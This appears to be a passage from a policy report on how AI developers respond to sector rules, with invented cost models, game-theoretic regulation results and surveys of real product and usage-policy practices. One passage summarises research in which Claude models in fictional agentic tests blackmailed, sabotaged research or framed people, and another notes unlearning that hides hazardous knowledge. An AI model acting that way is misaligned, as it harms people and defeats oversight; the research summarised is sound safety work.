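A developer that sells Alder to four sectors can compare what it would earn from segmentation, following the strictest rule everywhere, gaming and exit. The result depends heavily on the cost of keeping a separate version for each sector. The best guides to this choice are theoretical. One explains how strict rules spread between countries, based on other industries, and two are mathematical models of the bargain between a developer and its deployers. None of them uses an AI developer's financial accounts.

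### Bradford's conditions, from countries to sectors

Law professor Anu Bradford argued in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) that EU rules often become global standards without any treaty, because companies change their products to sell in Europe and then find it easier to sell the same product everywhere. *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014), a later version of the argument, gives five conditions for this to happen. The last column below applies them to sectors.

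| Condition | Between countries | Between sectors |
|---|---|---|
| Market power | Companies can't afford to lose the country's customers | The developer earns too much from the sector to leave it |
| Regulatory capacity | The regulator has expertise and can shut out firms that break its rules | The sector regulator can test products and stop their sale |
| Preference for strict rules | The country's rules are stricter than others | The sector's rule is the most demanding |
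| Inelastic targets | The rule covers something that can't easily move abroad, such as consumers | A company can't easily move its product out of the sector |
| Non-divisibility | Different standards for different markets are impossible or too expensive | Separate versions for different sectors are impossible or too expensive |

The fourth condition holds less well for sectors. European consumers stay in Europe when its rules become stricter, but the health company can relabel its symptom checker as a wellness companion. A strict sector rule is therefore easier to escape than a strict national one, unless the regulator looks beyond the label.

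The first four conditions only get a company to comply in the strict market. The fifth determines whether it applies the same standard elsewhere, and Bradford (2021) said in an interview, *The European Union in a globalised world*, that it "does the most analytical work". Bradford describes three reasons why a company might be unable to divide its product:

- **Legal.** When the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, the merger failed worldwide, although US authorities had cleared it. Similarly, an order to remove data from Alder's weights would affect all four products.
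- **Technical.** Google had difficulty isolating its European data collection, so it adjusted its global operations to EU privacy rules. Retraining Alder to correct a bias would also change every product that uses the new weights.
- **Economic.** Dow Chemical could have made different chemicals for different markets, but announced that all its production would meet the EU's rules. A developer might likewise find four versions of Alder too expensive to maintain.

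A company might also keep one standard to protect its brand, since customers may resent getting a less safe product than someone else.

When a company can cheaply vary its products or practices by market, it follows a strict rule only where that rule applies. Film distributors put region codes on DVDs, car makers use different technologies for different emission standards, and a multinational can give its European staff longer holidays than its American staff. Bradford adds that technical barriers to varying a product by market may not last, because companies have a reason to invent ways around them.

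### What a separate version costs

The costs of general-purpose models favour selling one product widely. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) describes a large fixed cost for training, an additional cost for each version fine-tuned for particular customers, and a low cost of running the model. A developer that trained a second Alder from scratch for hospitals would pay the largest of these costs twice, which it could avoid by adding a hospital filter instead.

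Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish between early and late "forking". A product forks early if a rule requires different training data or a different model, and late if the company can comply with a superficial change. Tesla forked late when it used a software update to limit its driver-assistance system in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. Most of the layers above Alder's weights also allow late forking, so the age filter for schools and the audit log for banks need no retraining.

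The developer also has to get the right version to the right customer. Siegmann and Anderljung expect this to be cheap between countries, because a company can check a customer's internet address. But the address won't show whether a customer is using Alder to help pupils or to rank job applicants, so the developer would have to ask customers about their uses and perhaps monitor them. American farmers have a similar problem with genetically modified crops. According to Bradford, those who grow both modified and unmodified varieties must prevent pollen from drifting between fields and use separate equipment and storage. Some avoid the expense by growing only crops the EU has approved.

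A company that already sells different versions of a product has less to gain from a single standard. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the EU's AI rules were likely to spread abroad for medical devices and for software that hires and manages workers, but less likely to for credit scoring, because financial firms already adapt their products to national laws. They were predicting how rules would spread between countries, before the AI Act's text was final. But their reasoning also applies to sectors, so a separate Alder for banks might cost relatively little extra.

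### A model with invented numbers

Suppose, for now, that one company develops Alder and also sells all four products. Each sector brings in yearly revenue. Each rule reduces the value of that revenue, because testing and paperwork cost money and a slower or more cautious product loses sales. Health has the strictest rule. Each separate version also costs money to build and maintain. All the figures are invented.

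| Sector | Revenue | Loss under the sector's own rule | Loss under health's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 40 | 8 | 8 |
| Finance | 60 | 3 | 12 |
| Education | 20 | 2 | 4 |
| Employment | 30 | 4 | 6 |
| **Total** | **150** | **17** | **30** |

If each version costs 3, a developer that segments needs four versions and earns 150 − 17 − (4 × 3) = 121. Applying health's rule everywhere needs one version and earns the developer 150 − 30 − 3 = 117, so segmentation earns the developer 4 more.

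If each version costs 5, segmentation earns 150 − 17 − (4 × 5) = 113 and following the strictest rule earns 150 − 30 − 5 = 115, so following the strictest rule is now better by 2.

If the developer moves from segmentation to the strictest rule, it loses an extra 13 to health's rule (30 − 17) but saves the cost of three versions. The two responses earn the same when the three versions cost 13 in total, or about 4.3 each.

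Finance accounts for 9 of that 13, because health's rule costs the bank product 12 and finance's own rule costs it only 3. The developer could make one version for banks and sell a health-grade version to the other three sectors. The rules would then cost 8 + 3 + 4 + 6 = 21. If each version costs 3, this mixed approach earns 150 − 21 − 6 = 123, more than either pure response. It is the best lawful option when a version costs between 2 and 9. Below 2, education and employment are also worth separating, and above 9, even the bank version costs more than it saves.

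| Response | Versions | Earnings if a version costs 3 | Earnings if a version costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 4 | 121 | 113 |
| Strictest rule everywhere | 1 | 117 | 115 |
| Bank version plus health-grade version | 2 | 123 | 119 |

The model probably understates the cost of following the strictest rule, because it assumes that a product that satisfies the health regulator will satisfy all the others. In practice, banks also have to explain refusals and some employers need bias audits, and medical testing would provide neither. Bradford notes that when regulators are strict about different things, a company that can't divide its product may have to meet a combined standard stricter than any single regulator's. If these additions cost another 6, following the strictest rule would earn only 111 when each version costs 3, and it wouldn't earn more than segmentation until a version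 cost more than about 6.3.

### When gaming pays

Suppose that gaming needs only one version, which costs 3, that new labels and disclaimers cost 1 for each of the four sectors, and that getting caught costs 100. Gaming then earns 150 − 4 − 3 = 143, minus 100 times the chance of being caught. It beats segmentation, which earns 121, if that chance is below 22%, and the two-version approach, which earns 123, if it is below 20%.

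The size of the penalty matters as much as the chance of detection. A penalty of 100 equals eight months of lost sales in all four sectors. A fine alone might be much smaller. At the AI Act's top rate of 7% of turnover, it would be 10.5 if these four sectors were the developer's whole business. The developer would then earn 132.5 from gaming even if regulators caught it every year but let it keep selling. This is why Bradford's second condition includes the power to shut a company out of the market.

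A developer can also game one rule and obey the others. Relabelling the symptom checker would save 7, since the label costs 1 and complying with health's rule costs 8. Relabelling the bank product would save only 2. If the penalty for being caught were 100 in both cases, gaming would be worthwhile in health when the chance of being caught was below 7%, and in finance when it was below 2%. Developers therefore have the most to gain from gaming the strictest regulator's rule, so that regulator needs the best enforcement.

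These calculations assume that the developer cares only about average earnings. A cautious company might avoid even a 10% chance of losing 100. The calculations also leave out harm to patients and job applicants, which affects the developer's earnings only if someone sues or customers leave.

### When leaving a sector pays

Leaving pays when a sector brings in less than it costs to serve. Under segmentation with versions at 3, each sector contributes its revenue minus its own rule and its own version:

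- Health: 40 − 8 − 3 = 29
- Finance: 60 − 3 − 3 = 54
- Education: 20 − 2 − 3 = 15
- Employment: 30 − 4 − 3 = 23

The developer would stay in all four sectors. As costs rose, it would leave education first, because education has the least revenue to cover the cost of a version, even though its rule is the cheapest to meet. Legal risk could also make it leave education. A 5% yearly chance of a lawsuit costing 400 has an expected cost of 20 a year, more than education contributes.

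Under a single strict standard, the developer must also consider what health's rule costs it in the other sectors. Leaving health would lose the developer 32 (40 − 8) and save it at most 13 in the other three sectors, so it would stay. If revenue from health were only 15, leaving would lose 7 and could save more than that.

Some companies in other industries have had little reason to adapt. EU rules on recycling cars and limiting toxic metals in them had little effect on American car makers, which, according to Bradford, sold almost no cars in the EU. Japanese and Korean manufacturers sold many there and did adapt.

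### Splitting revenue with deployers

In practice, separate companies often build the four products, and the developer receives only part of the revenue. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, model this arrangement in three steps. The developer and a deployer first agree how to divide the revenue. The developer then pays to bring the model to some level of performance, and the deployer can pay to improve it further for its own sector. Each knows the other's costs, and both get nothing if they fail to agree.

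A deployer's choice depends mainly on whether its share of the revenue would cover its unavoidable costs if it sold the model without improving it, and whether a small improvement would bring in more than it costs. If both are true, it invests in the product. If only the first is true, it sells the model as it is, which Laufer and colleagues call free-riding. If only the second is true, its choice depends on whether a larger investment would be profitable. If neither is true, it stays out of the market.

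This model has no regulator, but we can treat a sector's rule as an unavoidable cost. Suppose a tutoring company pays the 2 for education's rule and the 3 for its version. If Alder's developer takes 80% of the revenue of 20, the company keeps 4, which doesn't cover its costs of 5. It stays out, even though the two companies could have made 15 together. The developer could fix this by taking a smaller share in education. If it insists on the same share in every sector, it may lose education while still making deals with the banks and hospitals.

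The split also affects who wants to segment. If the health company pays for medical testing, the developer doesn't directly bear the cost of 8, so it might sell everyone the same plain model and leave each deployer to adapt it. It would have a reason to build a health version only if hospitals paid more for one or deployers couldn't meet the rule without its help.

### How a weak rule can reduce safety

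*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) adds a regulator that sets a minimum level of safety for the developer, the deployer or both. In the simplest version, safety is a single number, and revenue rises in proportion to it. The developer moves first. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so each further improvement costs more than the last.

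With no regulation and an equal split of revenue, each company adds 0.25 to the product's safety, for a total of 0.50. Each receives half of the revenue (0.25) and pays 0.0625, leaving about 0.19.

Now suppose a regulator requires the deployer's finished product to reach 0.49, a lower safety level than it already had, and requires nothing of the developer. The developer now knows that the deployer must make up any shortfall. If the split stayed equal, the developer could add no safety and still receive half of 0.49, or about 0.245, at no cost. The deployer would do all the safety work and keep almost nothing, but it would still be slightly better off than if it left the market.

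The companies can foresee this when they negotiate. Laufer and colleagues assume that the companies choose the split that gives them the highest combined payoff. The first two columns below show the result, and the third shows what happens if the regulator also sets a minimum for the developer.

| | No rule | Minimum of 0.49 for the deployer only | Minimum of 0.50 for the developer and 1.00 for the deployer |
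|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's share of revenue | 50% | 88% | 50% |
| Safety added by the developer | 0.25 | 0.245 | 0.50 |
| Safety of the finished product | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Developer's payoff | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Deployer's payoff | 0.19 | 0 | 0.25 |

The weak rule slightly reduces safety, but it nearly doubles the developer's payoff and leaves the deployer with nothing. The stronger rules on both companies double the product's safety and make both better off than with no rule. The companies couldn't reach that result by promising each other to invest more without regulation to make the promises credible, because the deployer moves last and would profit by breaking its promise after the developer had paid.

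Laufer and colleagues prove that, with these cost curves, the same kind of backfiring can happen under any split in which both companies receive some revenue. For each such split, some minimum just below the unregulated level of safety will backfire if it applies only to the deployer. A minimum at or above the unregulated level can't backfire. The mistake can be hard for a regulator to avoid because one minimum often has to cover many products. In another of their examples, one developer supplies three deployers in different fields, and a common minimum for the deployers reduces safety in two of the fields and in total.

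The model leaves out some things that matter for Alder. In the model, companies either comply or leave, so they can't game the rule. Buyers also pay more for every improvement in safety, which may be true of hospitals but is less obvious for employers, since rejected applicants don't choose the CV screener. Finally, the model has only one developer, but a deployer with a choice of suppliers could refuse to give up 88% of its revenue.

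Even so, the model gives a reason to be careful when a developer argues for regulating only the uses of AI. In the example, the developer earns most when a weak rule applies only to its customers, and less when it must meet a minimum itself. Many sector rules apply mainly to deployers, although the EU also places some duties on developers.

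## Do developers give the model different behaviour in each sector?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all sell AI products for particular sectors. Most of these products differ from the general ones in their contracts, data handling or connected sources, and a few also behave differently. The clearest public case of a developer using the same weights but giving two groups of customers different behaviour is in cybersecurity and biology research, outside the four sectors this report covers.

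Most of the evidence is the companies' own descriptions of their products and contract terms. Some experiments show whether training a model for one context changes its behaviour in others, and credit bureaus offer a precedent from another industry.

Alder's developer could segment by changing only the contract, or go as far as training a separate Alder for hospitals. Shallow changes are cheaper, and the invented figures favoured segmentation only when a version cost little. But shallow changes are also easier for a customer to get around.

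### Contract terms

A contract can specify who may use Alder, for what purpose, and who pays if something goes wrong. The developer has to do some legal work to write it, and has to monitor customers if it wants to enforce it. But the contract doesn't change any of Alder's answers, so it fails whenever a customer breaks the terms and the developer doesn't notice.

OpenAI used to sort its customers by use much more than it does now. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) records case-by-case requirements in 2021 and an "App Review" process in 2022, in which software firms submitted their apps to OpenAI. By November 2022 OpenAI had stopped requiring them to register and relied on monitoring instead. It added guidance for high-risk industries in 2023 and for particular services in 2024, then adopted one set of policies for all its products in October 2025. During those years the EU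 adopted the AI Act, and Illinois and Colorado passed laws on hiring software, but the added sector regulation evidently didn't lead OpenAI to keep separate policies.

OpenAI can still lift some restrictions for a specific partner, and gives national security, intelligence and law enforcement work as its example. It considers the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply. Its approval covers only that partner, use and set of conditions, so a hospital that got an exception for one project would have to ask again for the next.

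Anthropic also makes its main contractual exception for governments, and has no matching clause for private hospitals or banks. Its *Usage Policy* covers everyone who uses its models, but the company may tailor the restrictions for certain government customers to fit their public mission and legal powers, if it first judges that the contract and safeguards adequately address the potential harms.

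OpenAI's *Terms & policies* page lists Financial Services Terms, which govern ChatGPT for Financial Services and a set of financial plugins. The page also lists separate terms for advertising, merchants' product feeds and a payment wallet, so OpenAI seems to write new terms whenever a product has unusual features. Separate terms for finance don't show that the model answers a banker's question differently.

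### Data handling

A developer can change where it stores a customer's data, how long it keeps them, who may read them and whether it trains on them. Hospitals often can't buy a product without such changes. Under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, a company that handles identifiable patient data for a hospital must sign a "business associate agreement", which requires it to protect the data.

OpenAI offers these agreements to eligible customers. In January 2026, AJMC (2026) reported that ChatGPT for Healthcare, which OpenAI sells to hospitals, ran on GPT-5.2 models. So did OpenAI's programming interface, through which software firms build their own products. A hospital was therefore buying the same generation of model as other customers, with a different contract and different tools around it. (ChatGPT for Healthcare is a separate product from ChatGPT Health, the consumer product that did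 badly on some emergency cases.)

Some protections that matter to a hospital or school are standard for every business customer. Under OpenAI's *Business terms*, the company does not use customers' content to develop or improve its services, whether the customer is a hospital or an advertising agency. The terms also make each customer, including a hospital, solely responsible for checking whether an output is accurate and suitable for its use.

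If a developer protects privacy by keeping no data, it can't easily look for misuse. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the launch announcement for two of its 2026 models, describes a system meant to avoid this trade-off. Customers store the data in cloud infrastructure that they control, and by default they do any human review themselves. Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers in finance, healthcare, manufacturing, law, retail and other industries, and is offering the same system to all of them. Its weakness is that a customer who is misusing the model may also be the one reviewing the evidence.

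Microsoft sells OpenAI's models to US agencies through a separate government cloud. This changes who runs the servers and where the data go, but doesn't by itself change what a model will say.

### Instructions and connected sources

Standing instructions are the easiest way to change a model's behaviour. Alder's developer could tell the tutor to ask a question before giving an answer, and tell the symptom checker to look for signs of an emergency first. Each version takes a few pages of text and some testing.

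OpenAI gave ChatGPT different behaviour for students in July 2025 by adding study mode, which guides them through a problem with questions and hints. OpenAI said study mode ran on custom system instructions it had written with teachers and other education specialists. It warned that this could make the behaviour inconsistent between conversations, and planned to train the behaviour into its main models later. Students could switch study mode off. Anthropic had released a similar learning mode for universities in April 2025.

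Education is therefore one of the best examples of developers changing a model's behaviour for a sector, even though it has the fewest binding rules of the four. England began asking for this kind of tutoring in its standards only in January 2026, after both products had appeared, so demand from teachers and universities explains the change better than regulation does.

Instructions fail when the model doesn't follow them, and they proved unreliable against bias in the hiring and lending experiments described earlier.

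Connecting the model to other sources changes the information it works from. Anthropic's financial product, from July 2025, connects Claude to suppliers of market and company data. Its healthcare product, from January 2026, adds sources such as the rules on what US public health insurance covers. These connections can make answers much more useful and easier to check, but the developer has to pay for licences and keep the links working, and an outdated source can produce a confident wrong answer. The connections also don't change the model's own tendencies, so if Alder marks down older applicants, a better database of job titles won't stop it.

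### Filters

A filter can block a request, block an answer or send the request to another model. Anthropic uses small AI classifiers to detect risky biology requests. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the first classifiers blocked almost all biology queries to Claude Fable 5 at launch and sent them to a less capable model, because the company feared that someone might misuse the strongest model's knowledge. Anthropic expected this to frustrate legitimate users.

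Anthropic has since made the filters more precise. It reports that harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology trigger the newer ones 85% less often. Research and development questions in the life sciences still go to its Opus models.

These filters sort requests by topic rather than by customer, but they still affect sectors unequally. In a hypothetical example, a hospital and a bank each send 10,000 harmless questions a day. Biology or medicine comes up in 6,000 of the hospital's questions and 10 of the bank's, and the filter wrongly blocks 5% of the questions on those topics. The hospital loses 300 answers a day, while the bank loses one every two days. An 85% cut in false alarms would still leave the hospital losing 45 a day. A developer that applies one filter to everybody can therefore end up with a product that works well in a bank and badly in a clinic, without having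 decided to treat the sectors differently.

A filter can also check the model's answer before the user sees it. Microsoft's healthcare agent service, which it previewed in 2024, added checks for invented or missing clinical facts and for statements without a source. These checks are closer to what a medical regulator would want, but they need their own testing because they may miss an error or remove a correct warning.

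### Access checks

An access check determines which customers get past a filter. For example, Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different levels of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos is for vetted people and organisations working in cybersecurity or the life sciences. Anthropic has since released version 5.2 of both.

On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, the company reported scores of 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1. The two versions have the same weights, so the safeguards probably explain most of the gap. When the safeguards were triggered during a cybersecurity task, an older Opus model completed it. A regulator who looked up the model's score would need to ask which customers get the version that earned it.

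Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page, updated in October 2026, sets out what customers must do to have fewer requests blocked. Individuals can apply only for the lowest of three tiers, Defense Access. Red Team Access and Specialized Access are for organisations, and Anthropic reviews each Specialized Access applicant in depth with the US government. Applicants describe their security work, prove who they are and attest to their own security controls. By default, they must also let Anthropic retain data to look for misuse. Anthropic can later narrow or withdraw access, and its usage policy still applies in full.

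Approval covers work on the organisation's own code, products and infrastructure. A security company that wants to use the model on a customer's systems needs separate approval for each service, and may show the customer only finished work, such as a report. Anthropic isn't yet taking applications for products that customers use themselves. If a developer ran a medical programme on the same terms, a hospital's own doctors could get the less restricted Alder, but the health company couldn't offer it to patients through the symptom checker.

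The Life Sciences Verification Program works on the same principle. It gives research and development professionals access to Mythos 5.1 with biology safeguards designed for their work, while the other safeguards stay in place. Anthropic developed it with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by the time it launched the model. In 2025, before either programme existed, Anthropic was exempting some users from its output filters after manually checking their organisation, their compliance with its policies and their information security.

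Vetting takes staff time, delays legitimate users and can still fail if someone steals a login or passes on the results. But these programmes show that a developer can check who a customer is and change the model's behaviour accordingly.

Both programmes are meant to keep dangerous capabilities from attackers, not to satisfy the FDA or a bank supervisor, and neither follows the boundaries that sector regulators draw. A biologist designing a drug might qualify, but a doctor advising a patient isn't the intended user.

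### Separately trained versions

Training a separate version for a sector can change a model's knowledge, reasoning and refusals. Google has done this for education and health. In May 2024 it introduced LearnLM, a family of Gemini models tuned for teaching, and a year later it built LearnLM into its general model, Gemini 2.5. In May 2025 it also released MedGemma, open models with extra training on medical data, for software firms to adapt and validate.

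Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of custom models for US national security agencies, in June 2025. It said the models refused less often when working with classified material and understood intelligence documents better. The customers had asked for this behaviour, and no regulator had required it.

The developer pays for the extra training, then has to test each version and repeat the work when the underlying model improves. The model may not improve enough to justify this. In 2024 Jeong and colleagues compared several open medical language models with the general models they were built from. The medical version was clearly better in only about one comparison in eight, and worse more often than that. Those models are old now, but a developer still can't assume that extra medical training leads to better medical answers.

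Removing knowledge from a model is harder than adding it. A developer might want to remove knowledge of how to break into computers from a school version of Alder, and researchers have proposed several "unlearning" methods for this. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined public models that had gone through unlearning for cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. The school version might therefore pass its test but still contain the knowledge, and a skilled enough pupil might recover it.

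### Does training for one context stay there?

If Alder's developer trains separate weights for the clinic, that training doesn't affect its other products. Most developers would rather train one model to behave suitably in every setting. They then need some behaviours to appear only in the clinic, such as giving firm instructions to a patient with chest pain, and others to appear in every product, such as being honest about uncertainty.

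Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that training a model on one kind of situation can change its behaviour in very different ones. They tested older Claude models in fictional scenarios where the model, acting as an agent, could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs. After they trained it on conversations in which the model gave careful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma, the rate fell to about 1%, even though those conversations involved no tools and no threat to the model itself.

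Training on near-copies of the scenarios worked less well. About 10,000 examples of good behaviour reduced the rate of misbehaviour to 15%. Examples that also gave the model's ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set reduced it to about 1%. However, this training did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. The advice data did better on those audits with about 1/28 as much text.

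Any regulator that publishes its tests risks inflated scores. A developer could train Alder on cases that closely resemble the FDA's benchmark and get an excellent score, while the model's behaviour with real patients changed little.

Kutasov and colleagues also found that Claude 4's safety training, nearly all of which took place in ordinary chats, didn't hold up well when the model used tools. Alder might similarly behave well as a tutor and worse as a CV screener that can send rejection emails. In the Kutasov tests, Claude 4 also misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Deployers often rename the model, so a bank that calls Alder "Penny" could weaken some of its training. That is a guess based on one model in a fictional story, but a bank could easily test it.

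Lindsey (2026), who also works at Anthropic, is more pessimistic about how far training spreads. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team investigates the causes of unwanted behaviour, so it probably sees a disproportionate number of cases where the training didn't carry over.

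The two accounts are compatible if how far the effects of training spread depends on both what the developer teaches and what the model learned before. Kutasov and colleagues found that teaching a model reasons had broad effects, while training it by imitation had narrow ones. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the models' intended values, then gave them identical further training. The models could end up with different values depending on the documents. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated an OpenAI experiment that rewarded traits such as truthfulness. One open model improved in areas outside its training, but the effect was much weaker in other models.

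None of these experiments trained a model for clinics and then tested it on loans. For now, Alder's developer can't assume that what the model learns for one sector will affect only that sector, or that a correction will work in all four. It therefore has to test each product after each update, which adds to the cost of both segmentation and a single version.

### What differs in each product

The table covers products for which the companies have described what changed. It gives the date of each description because the company may have replaced the model since then.

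| Product | Weights | Behaviour | Terms or data handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT for Healthcare (January 2026) | GPT-5.2 models, also available to other customers | Medical sources and hospital tools can change the answers | Health privacy agreement available |
| OpenAI, study mode (July 2025) | General model | Different, through instructions | Part of ordinary ChatGPT |
| Anthropic, finance and healthcare products (July 2025, January 2026) | General Claude models | Sector sources can change the answers | Health product supports HIPAA compliance |
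| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 (2026) | Same as Fable 5.1 | Fewer blocks in cybersecurity and biology | Vetting and security conditions |
| Anthropic, Claude Gov (June 2025) | Custom models | Fewer refusals of classified material | Government contracts |
| Google, Gemini with LearnLM (May 2025) | General model that includes the teaching-focused training | Different when the user chooses learning tools | Separate protections for school accounts |
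| Google, MedGemma (May 2025) | Extra medical training | Different | Deployers must validate it for their own use |

Independent tests could show whether these descriptions are accurate, but most have covered only one version. Neither Ramaswamy and colleagues nor Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the same cases to ChatGPT Health and ordinary ChatGPT, so we can't tell whether the health product handles emergencies better or worse than the general one.

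Such a comparison would be easy to run. Researchers could give both products the same cases many times, in the same format, then repeat the test with the hospital's own sources switched off. If the difference disappeared, the sources would be the cause. Until someone does this, hospitals that pay for a sector version are relying largely on the seller's claims.

### One credit file, two reports

Credit bureaus have sold different reports to different kinds of customers for decades. A US bureau keeps one file on each consumer's debts, payments and bankruptcies, and uses it to produce one report for lenders and another for employers.

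A lender usually gets a credit score with the report, but an employer gets only the report. The large bureaus also typically omit the applicant's year of birth, any reference to a spouse, and full account numbers from the employer's version. An employer's check doesn't lower the applicant's score.

The law explains only some of these differences. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets a bureau sell a report only for a permitted purpose. An employer must certify that it has told the applicant in writing that it may obtain a report, and that the applicant has given written permission. Before rejecting someone because of the report, the employer must give them a copy of it and a summary of their rights, whereas a lender can refuse first and send a notice afterwards. The Act also bars the bureau from giving an employer medical information unless it is relevant to the job and the applicant specifically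 consents.

But the Act doesn't order bureaus to remove the year of birth or the score. Leaving out age and marital status helps employers avoid discrimination claims, because it is hard to accuse them of using information they never had. The score predicts whether someone will repay a debt but has no proven value for predicting job performance. So discrimination law gives employers a reason to want the shorter report, and the bureau has a commercial reason to supply it.

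Any error in the file appears in both reports. If a bureau records somebody else's unpaid debt in an applicant's file, a lender and an employer may both turn the applicant down. The bureau can correct the error once for all future reports, much as a developer might hope to correct a bias in Alder.

The comparison fails for the model's weights. A credit file has separate fields, so the bureau can delete the year of birth and be certain that the employer never sees it, though the age of the oldest account may still give a hint. The developer can use the same technique, about as reliably, to remove birth dates from CVs before Alder reads them. But Alder's weights have no field for age, so the developer can't delete what Alder has learned about older workers in the same way. The precedent therefore supports segmenting the data that go into a model much better than segmenting the model.

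Credit bureaus also have to know the customer's purpose before they sell a report. OpenAI stopped registering applications in 2022, and most developers now sell general access without checking whether a customer is a lender or a recruiter. The verification programmes are much more like the credit bureaus' checks, but they apply only to capabilities that the developer considers dangerous.

### Regulation or marketing?

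Regulation clearly explains the health privacy agreements, since a hospital would break the law without one, but it explains much less of the models' behaviour. The tutoring modes came before England's standards included anything like them, and the financial connections give analysts data they already pay for. Developers separate products for doctors from products for patients, as the FDA's guidance on decision support does, but they would probably do so anyway because hospitals buy through long contracts and patients download an app.

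No sector regulator's rule requires the two levels of safeguards in Anthropic's verification programmes. Anthropic says it uses them because of the risk of misuse. The programmes aren't ordinary marketing either, since the US government helps to review applicants and to design access for biologists.

Developers therefore commonly vary contracts, data handling and connected sources by sector. They also vary the model's behaviour for teaching, national security, cybersecurity and biology research, though mostly not because of regulators. There is little sign yet of a developer giving banks or recruiters a model that behaves differently because a regulator demanded it.

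Developers' practice could change, because many of the rules that would give them a reason to vary a model's behaviour by sector, including Colorado's law and the EU's high-risk duties, haven't started. If a hiring product changes its behaviour just before such a rule starts, and only for customers the rule covers, regulation will be the likely reason. The developer may instead have decided that one strict version is cheaper than two if the same change reaches every customer at once.

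## Do developers apply the strictest sector's rule everywhere?

The easiest way for a developer to apply one sector's rule to every customer is through its usage policy, because adding a clause doesn't require changing the model. OpenAI and Anthropic's revised policies, which both took effect in November 2026, limit emotion inference, automated decisions and professional advice. Most of the evidence in this section therefore concerns contract terms. The two precedents come from an older AI product and the car industry.

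### Emotion inference

OpenAI forbids customers to infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except when necessary for medical or safety reasons. The wording is close to the EU's ban, but OpenAI's rule applies worldwide, so an employer in Texas can't use an OpenAI model to monitor its staff's moods. OpenAI has not extended the rule beyond the two settings that the EU chose.

Anthropic goes further and forbids customers from building or supporting systems that infer emotions in any setting, with the same two exceptions. Banks and shops that use Claude must therefore follow a rule that the EU wrote for employers and schools. Of the clauses compared here, this one comes closest to applying the strictest sector's rule everywhere.

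The table applies the literal wording to four uses.

| Use | EU AI Act | OpenAI's policy | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting anger in an employee's voice | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Detecting anger in a customer's voice | High-risk | Outside the emotion clause, though a separate clause on classifying people by biometric data may apply | Banned |
| Detecting boredom in a pupil's typed messages | Outside the ban | Banned | Banned |
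| Detecting distress in a patient's voice for medical reasons | High-risk | Allowed by the emotion clause | Allowed by the emotion clause |

The third row differs because the EU's rule covers only biometric data, while neither company's clause has that limit. I doubt either company wants to stop a tutor from noticing that a pupil is frustrated, but their contracts would let them object.

Older versions of Anthropic's policy suggest that its clauses on emotion recognition and biometric data probably came from the EU AI Act. The *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) had no emotion clause. The version that took effect on 6 June 2024, twelve weeks after the European Parliament approved the Act, banned emotion recognition with no exceptions. It also barred customers from using biometric data to infer certain traits, including trade union membership. The Act has nearly the same list of traits, and an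 American company probably wouldn't have thought to include trade unions by itself. Anthropic later added the medical and safety exceptions and replaced "people's emotions" with the Act's phrase, "emotions of a natural person".

OpenAI's changelog records an update on 29 January 2025 to clarify "prohibitions under applicable laws", four days before the EU ban began to apply. That update probably added the emotion clause, which was certainly in OpenAI's October 2025 policy. OpenAI itself links its policies to the EU ban in *Complying with the EU AI Act’s Prohibited Practices Requirements*, a help page that lists the banned practices and refers customers to its usage policies.

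EU law therefore very likely prompted both clauses, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic covered every setting. One possible reason is that a ban covering every setting is easier to enforce, since a developer selling general access can't easily tell whether a recorded voice belongs to a customer or an employee.

### Human review

OpenAI has one rule for high-stakes uses. Customers may not automate actions that materially affect someone's rights, safety or access to essential services without human review. The policy's twelve examples of sensitive areas include education, employment, credit and medicine. The 2025 version covered "decisions" in thirteen areas, two of which OpenAI has since merged. The new version also covers transactions and submissions, which matters for agents that can submit forms as well as recommend them. Some of the areas, such as migration and product safety components,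 closely resemble the EU's high-risk categories. But the EU will require providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, keep technical documentation and test for accuracy, while OpenAI requires only a human reviewer and doesn't specify the reviewer's qualifications.

Anthropic is more specific. It lists eleven high-risk areas and requires a qualified person to review each recommendation "meaningfully" before anyone relies or acts on it. The reviewer must have the training or experience to judge the output, any licence that the law requires, and the authority to change the result. The person affected must also be told that AI was involved.

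Anthropic relaxed some of these duties in 2024, when it replaced its 2023 bans on automated decisions about credit, jobs and housing with a requirement for review by a qualified professional. This gave lenders and employers more freedom just as the EU was adopting strict rules for them. Anthropic already required professional review of legal, medical and financial advice to consumers in 2023, before the text of the AI Act was final, so EU law is a weaker explanation for that requirement than for the emotion clause.

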